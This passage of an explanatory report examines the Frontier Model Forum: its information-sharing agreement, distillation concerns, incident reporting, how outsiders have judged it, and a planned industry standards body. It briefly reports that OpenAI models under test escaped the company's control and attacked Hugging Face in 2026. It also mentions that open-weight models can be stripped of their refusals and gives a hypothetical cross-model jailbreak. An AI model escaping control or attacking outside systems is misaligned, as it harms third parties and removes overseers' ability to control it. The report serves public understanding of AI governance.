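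The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. Such agreements are much more controversial than sharing warnings. Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits to development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Because the bill covers both coordinated delays and information sharing, opposition to the delays could also hold up protection for sharing information about threats.

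#### Revenue or security?

There is a strong case that the work on distillation protects the companies' revenue. Bloomberg reported that cheap imitations could draw customers away, and that US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in annual profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the collaboration as a defence of the companies' commercial edge. *Tech Brew* judged that the financial threat probably mattered more to the companies than the security threat, since customers can download most Chinese models for free. The Forum's definition also depends on whether a student model was trained with permission, which does not determine how good the model's safeguards are.

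The security argument is that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and cheaply alter so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Meserole warned Congress that state-linked attackers could use copied abilities against the United States, and criminals could use any copy released openly.

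Meserole also testified that distillation had helped cut the lead of US models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in a related gap, with open-weight models 6–10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025 and 4–7 months behind in mid-2026. This is independent evidence that the gap has narrowed, but it does not show how much distillation contributed.

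Both readings are probably right. The agreement allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, so the exchange fits its terms only if copying is a security problem, and there are good reasons to think it is. But commercial interest may explain why the companies cooperated on this particular risk. A harder test is whether a company will warn its rivals about a flaw when it gains nothing from the warning. The Forum says that members have shared vulnerabilities, but it has not published an example.

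### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in any direction | Usually a company, which notifies a public authority | Mainly the affected company, sometimes with outside help |
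| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |

Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that works on several models. If it warns other developers, it is sharing information. If criminals then use the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the company may have a legal duty to report the incident, and its engineers would respond by closing the criminals' accounts and repairing the safeguard.

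The Forum's agreement covers only the first activity. In slides with the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that taking part in a sharing channel should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. It also thinks voluntary channels usually suit near misses better than mandatory reports do. This is a reasonable way to encourage candour, but as long as the Forum's channel excludes governments, six companies could learn about a near miss and no public authority would hear of it unless one of them chose to pass it on.

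### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents from several Forum members entered outside systems. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in August, but OpenAI still did not disclose some matters, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

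There is no public evidence that members used the Forum's channel in any of these incidents. Its exchanges are confidential, so members may have used it without disclosing that they did.

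## How have people outside the Forum judged it?

Outsiders disagreed from the start about what the Forum was. Some journalists described it as a lobby or a regulator, while AI safety researchers saw a chance for competitors to cooperate. In the most detailed study since then, Forum members showed more evidence of keeping their White House commitments than other companies did, but the study cannot establish that the Forum was the reason.

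### Expectations in 2023

On launch day, Confino (2023) suggested in a Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it, because companies would always know more than regulators about how they had built their models. He thought lawmakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

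Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a fellow at Harvard, objected to self-regulation in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She said that treating AI companies as the best judges of their models' harms was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. She wanted a body that included governments and civil society, and pointed to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content moderation. The board's decisions are enforceable, and a trust pays its members. She still called the Forum a step in the right direction, but hoped it would quickly let civil society and governments join. The Forum's members are still all companies, and there is no sign of the advisory board it promised.

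In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought that the Forum lent weight to the White House commitments. They noted that three of the seven companies behind those commitments, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were missing from the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later. They also suggested that the White House's support for information sharing might ease worries about antitrust law, but members still had those worries in 2026.

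The Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, had warned that companies racing to build advanced AI have incentives to cut corners on safety. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the Center hoped the Forum could reverse this dynamic if companies shared information and worked with outside experts. The Forum says its members now share information. But each company still decides when to release its models, so the Forum has done little to remove the incentive to be first.

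### Does the Forum lobby?

The Frontier Model Forum states in *Our mission* that it "does not engage in lobbying", and its website carried the same statement in September 2024. Whether this is true depends on what counts as lobbying.

The Forum does lobby, by Fagan's broad definition. It sent five public comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026. Four were on technical subjects: the misuse of AI models, the safety of chemical and biological models, a draft testing standard and the security of AI agents. The other, sent in March 2025, was on general policy and answered a request for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

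The Forum's director, Meserole, also testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists "policy solutions" among the hearing's subjects. Meserole's advice to strengthen existing information-sharing channels was a policy recommendation, and the Forum runs one of those channels.

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines lobbying more narrowly. It exempts testimony to congressional committees and written comments in public proceedings, so none of these activities contradicts the Forum's statement under that definition. Private meetings with officials to argue for or against a bill might contradict it, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the Forum says about those. Searching the lobbying register could not settle the matter, because organisations have to register only if their lobbying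 exceeds certain amounts of time and money.

The companies can also speak for themselves in Washington. Meserole appeared alongside a vice-president of Google at the June hearing, according to the witness list in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Confino's label fits the Forum's board, where most members work in policy or public affairs, better than it fits the Forum's mostly technical publications.

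### Scores on the White House commitments

The main quantitative evidence comes from researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside experts to red-team its models. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero means the team found too little public evidence, so it does not prove that the company broke its promise.

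The average score was 53 per cent. The Forum's six members took the top six places, with scores from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent and an average of 74.4. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

#### Points for membership

Companies earned some of these points by belonging to the Forum. Two of the 30 indicators concern forums for sharing information. All 16 companies earned the point for joining one, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only the six Forum members and Stability AI earned the point for joining a forum that shares information about risks. Membership also counted towards an indicator on sharing non-public information with other companies. For Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta, membership was the only justification the researchers gave for that point.

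The points look generous, because members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the study's cut-off. The Forum's earlier alerts about published work would not meet the researchers' requirement that shared information go beyond public disclosures.

Leaving out the two indicators on forums lowers Meta's score from 20 of 30 (66.7 per cent) to 18 of 28 (64.3 per cent). IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, met only one of the two, so its score rises slightly, from 16 of 30 (53.3 per cent) to 15 of 28 (53.6 per cent). The table gives the results for the six members and the top three non-members. Its last column also leaves out the indicator on sharing with other companies.

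| Company | Forum member | All 30 indicators | Without the two on forums | Also without sharing with companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83.3% | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80.0% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| Google | Yes | 76.7% | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73.3% | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| Amazon | Yes | 66.7% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Meta | Yes | 66.7% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| IBM | No | 53.3% | 53.6% | 51.9% |
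| Nvidia | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Salesforce | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.1% |

The Forum's members keep the top six places in every column. Removing all three indicators reduces their average lead over the ten other companies only from 33.8 to 31.6 percentage points, so points for membership explain very little of the gap.

#### Why the gap does not show that the Forum worked

The Forum requires companies to show a commitment to safety before they can join, so members would probably have scored well even if the Forum had done nothing.

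All six members were also among the first seven companies to make the White House commitments. Those seven, which signed in July 2023, averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the companies that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. The only early signer outside the Forum, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent. This is weak evidence that membership helps, because Inflection is a single company and was a start-up.

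Size may matter too, since a large company can more easily pay for safety work and for the documents that describe it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The type of business probably matters more. The commitments were aimed at developers of the most powerful models, and some made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

The Forum also had little time to have much effect. By the end of 2024 it had published eight issue briefs, four of them in the last two months of the year. Wang and colleagues mention its technical reports as helping companies keep voluntary commitments, but the Forum didn't publish the first one until April 2025. Its private working groups may have influenced members earlier. A better test would compare Amazon's and Meta's scores before and after they joined in May 2024, but the study has scores for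 only one date.

#### Where members did badly

Meta scored zero on all three indicators for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. It had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had begun. The commitment includes unreleased weights, though theft matters less for the many models that Meta lets anyone download. Amazon and Google met only one of the three indicators, and no Forum member met them all.

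Four of the six members earned no point for sharing information with government. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned one because of their own agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, not because of the Forum. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although the Forum's founders had included public understanding in their objectives.

### Later verdicts on the Forum itself

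The members of Congress who sponsored the July 2026 antitrust bill named the Forum as a credible channel for information, which is a sign of trust but not an assessment of its performance.

Critics have mostly complained that they cannot tell what the Forum achieves, as the Future of Life Institute did about the information-sharing agreement. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter said that some industry groups are a cheap way to get good publicity, while others are powerful and independent. The commenter did not know which kind the Forum was, and asked about its budget and whom its staff answer to. The Forum has a small budget and its staff answer to a board of company representatives, which does not suggest a powerful or independent body.

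### The plan for a Standards Authority

In 2026 three of the Forum's four founders began planning a separate body to set standards for the industry. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly proposed an AI standards body on 14 July, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator of this kind. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

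Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September they were still looking for a chief executive and had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House AI adviser until June.

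The Authority would do several things that the Forum does not:

| | The Forum | The proposed Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Publishes guidance and funds new tests | Would set testing standards and might test models itself |
| Safety incidents | Runs a voluntary channel for members and takes no part in mandatory reporting | Would set rules for reporting incidents |
| Outside auditors | Has published a report on third-party assessments | Would set the qualifications that auditors need |
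| Voluntary commitments | Describes how members carry them out | Would turn them into specific standards |
| Enforcement | No published powers | Not yet specified |

Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves most of its rules. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA. Without a similar law, an AI company could refuse to join the Authority, or leave when a rule became inconvenient. Meta might refuse, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

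#### Did the founders give up on the Forum?

The plan could mean that the founders considered the Forum inadequate. In 2023 they promised the White House to adopt shared standards through a joint body. Three years later, the Forum's guidance is still not binding. The founders could have given the Forum new powers, but three of them chose to start another organisation. Meta's reported opposition may help explain this choice, since Meta has a seat on the Forum's board and could resist changes there.

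The founders never said that the Forum would be a regulator, and their announcement gave it no power to inspect or punish anyone. Marketplace nevertheless called it a "regulatory body" in 2023, and Confino wrote that its purpose was to craft new regulations. An industry can also have one body to police it and another to represent it, as US securities firms do with FINRA and the trade association SIFMA.

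The founders' original aims explain why the Forum has no enforcement powers, but not why it has no shared standards, which a voluntary body could have agreed on. The new plan looks like an admission that the Forum has fallen short on standards. Pressure on the companies has also grown. The Straits Times linked OpenAI's September statement to rising fears about AI, and guidance that members may ignore is unlikely to calm those fears.

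If the Authority opens, the Forum could still be useful as a confidential place for companies to admit near misses.
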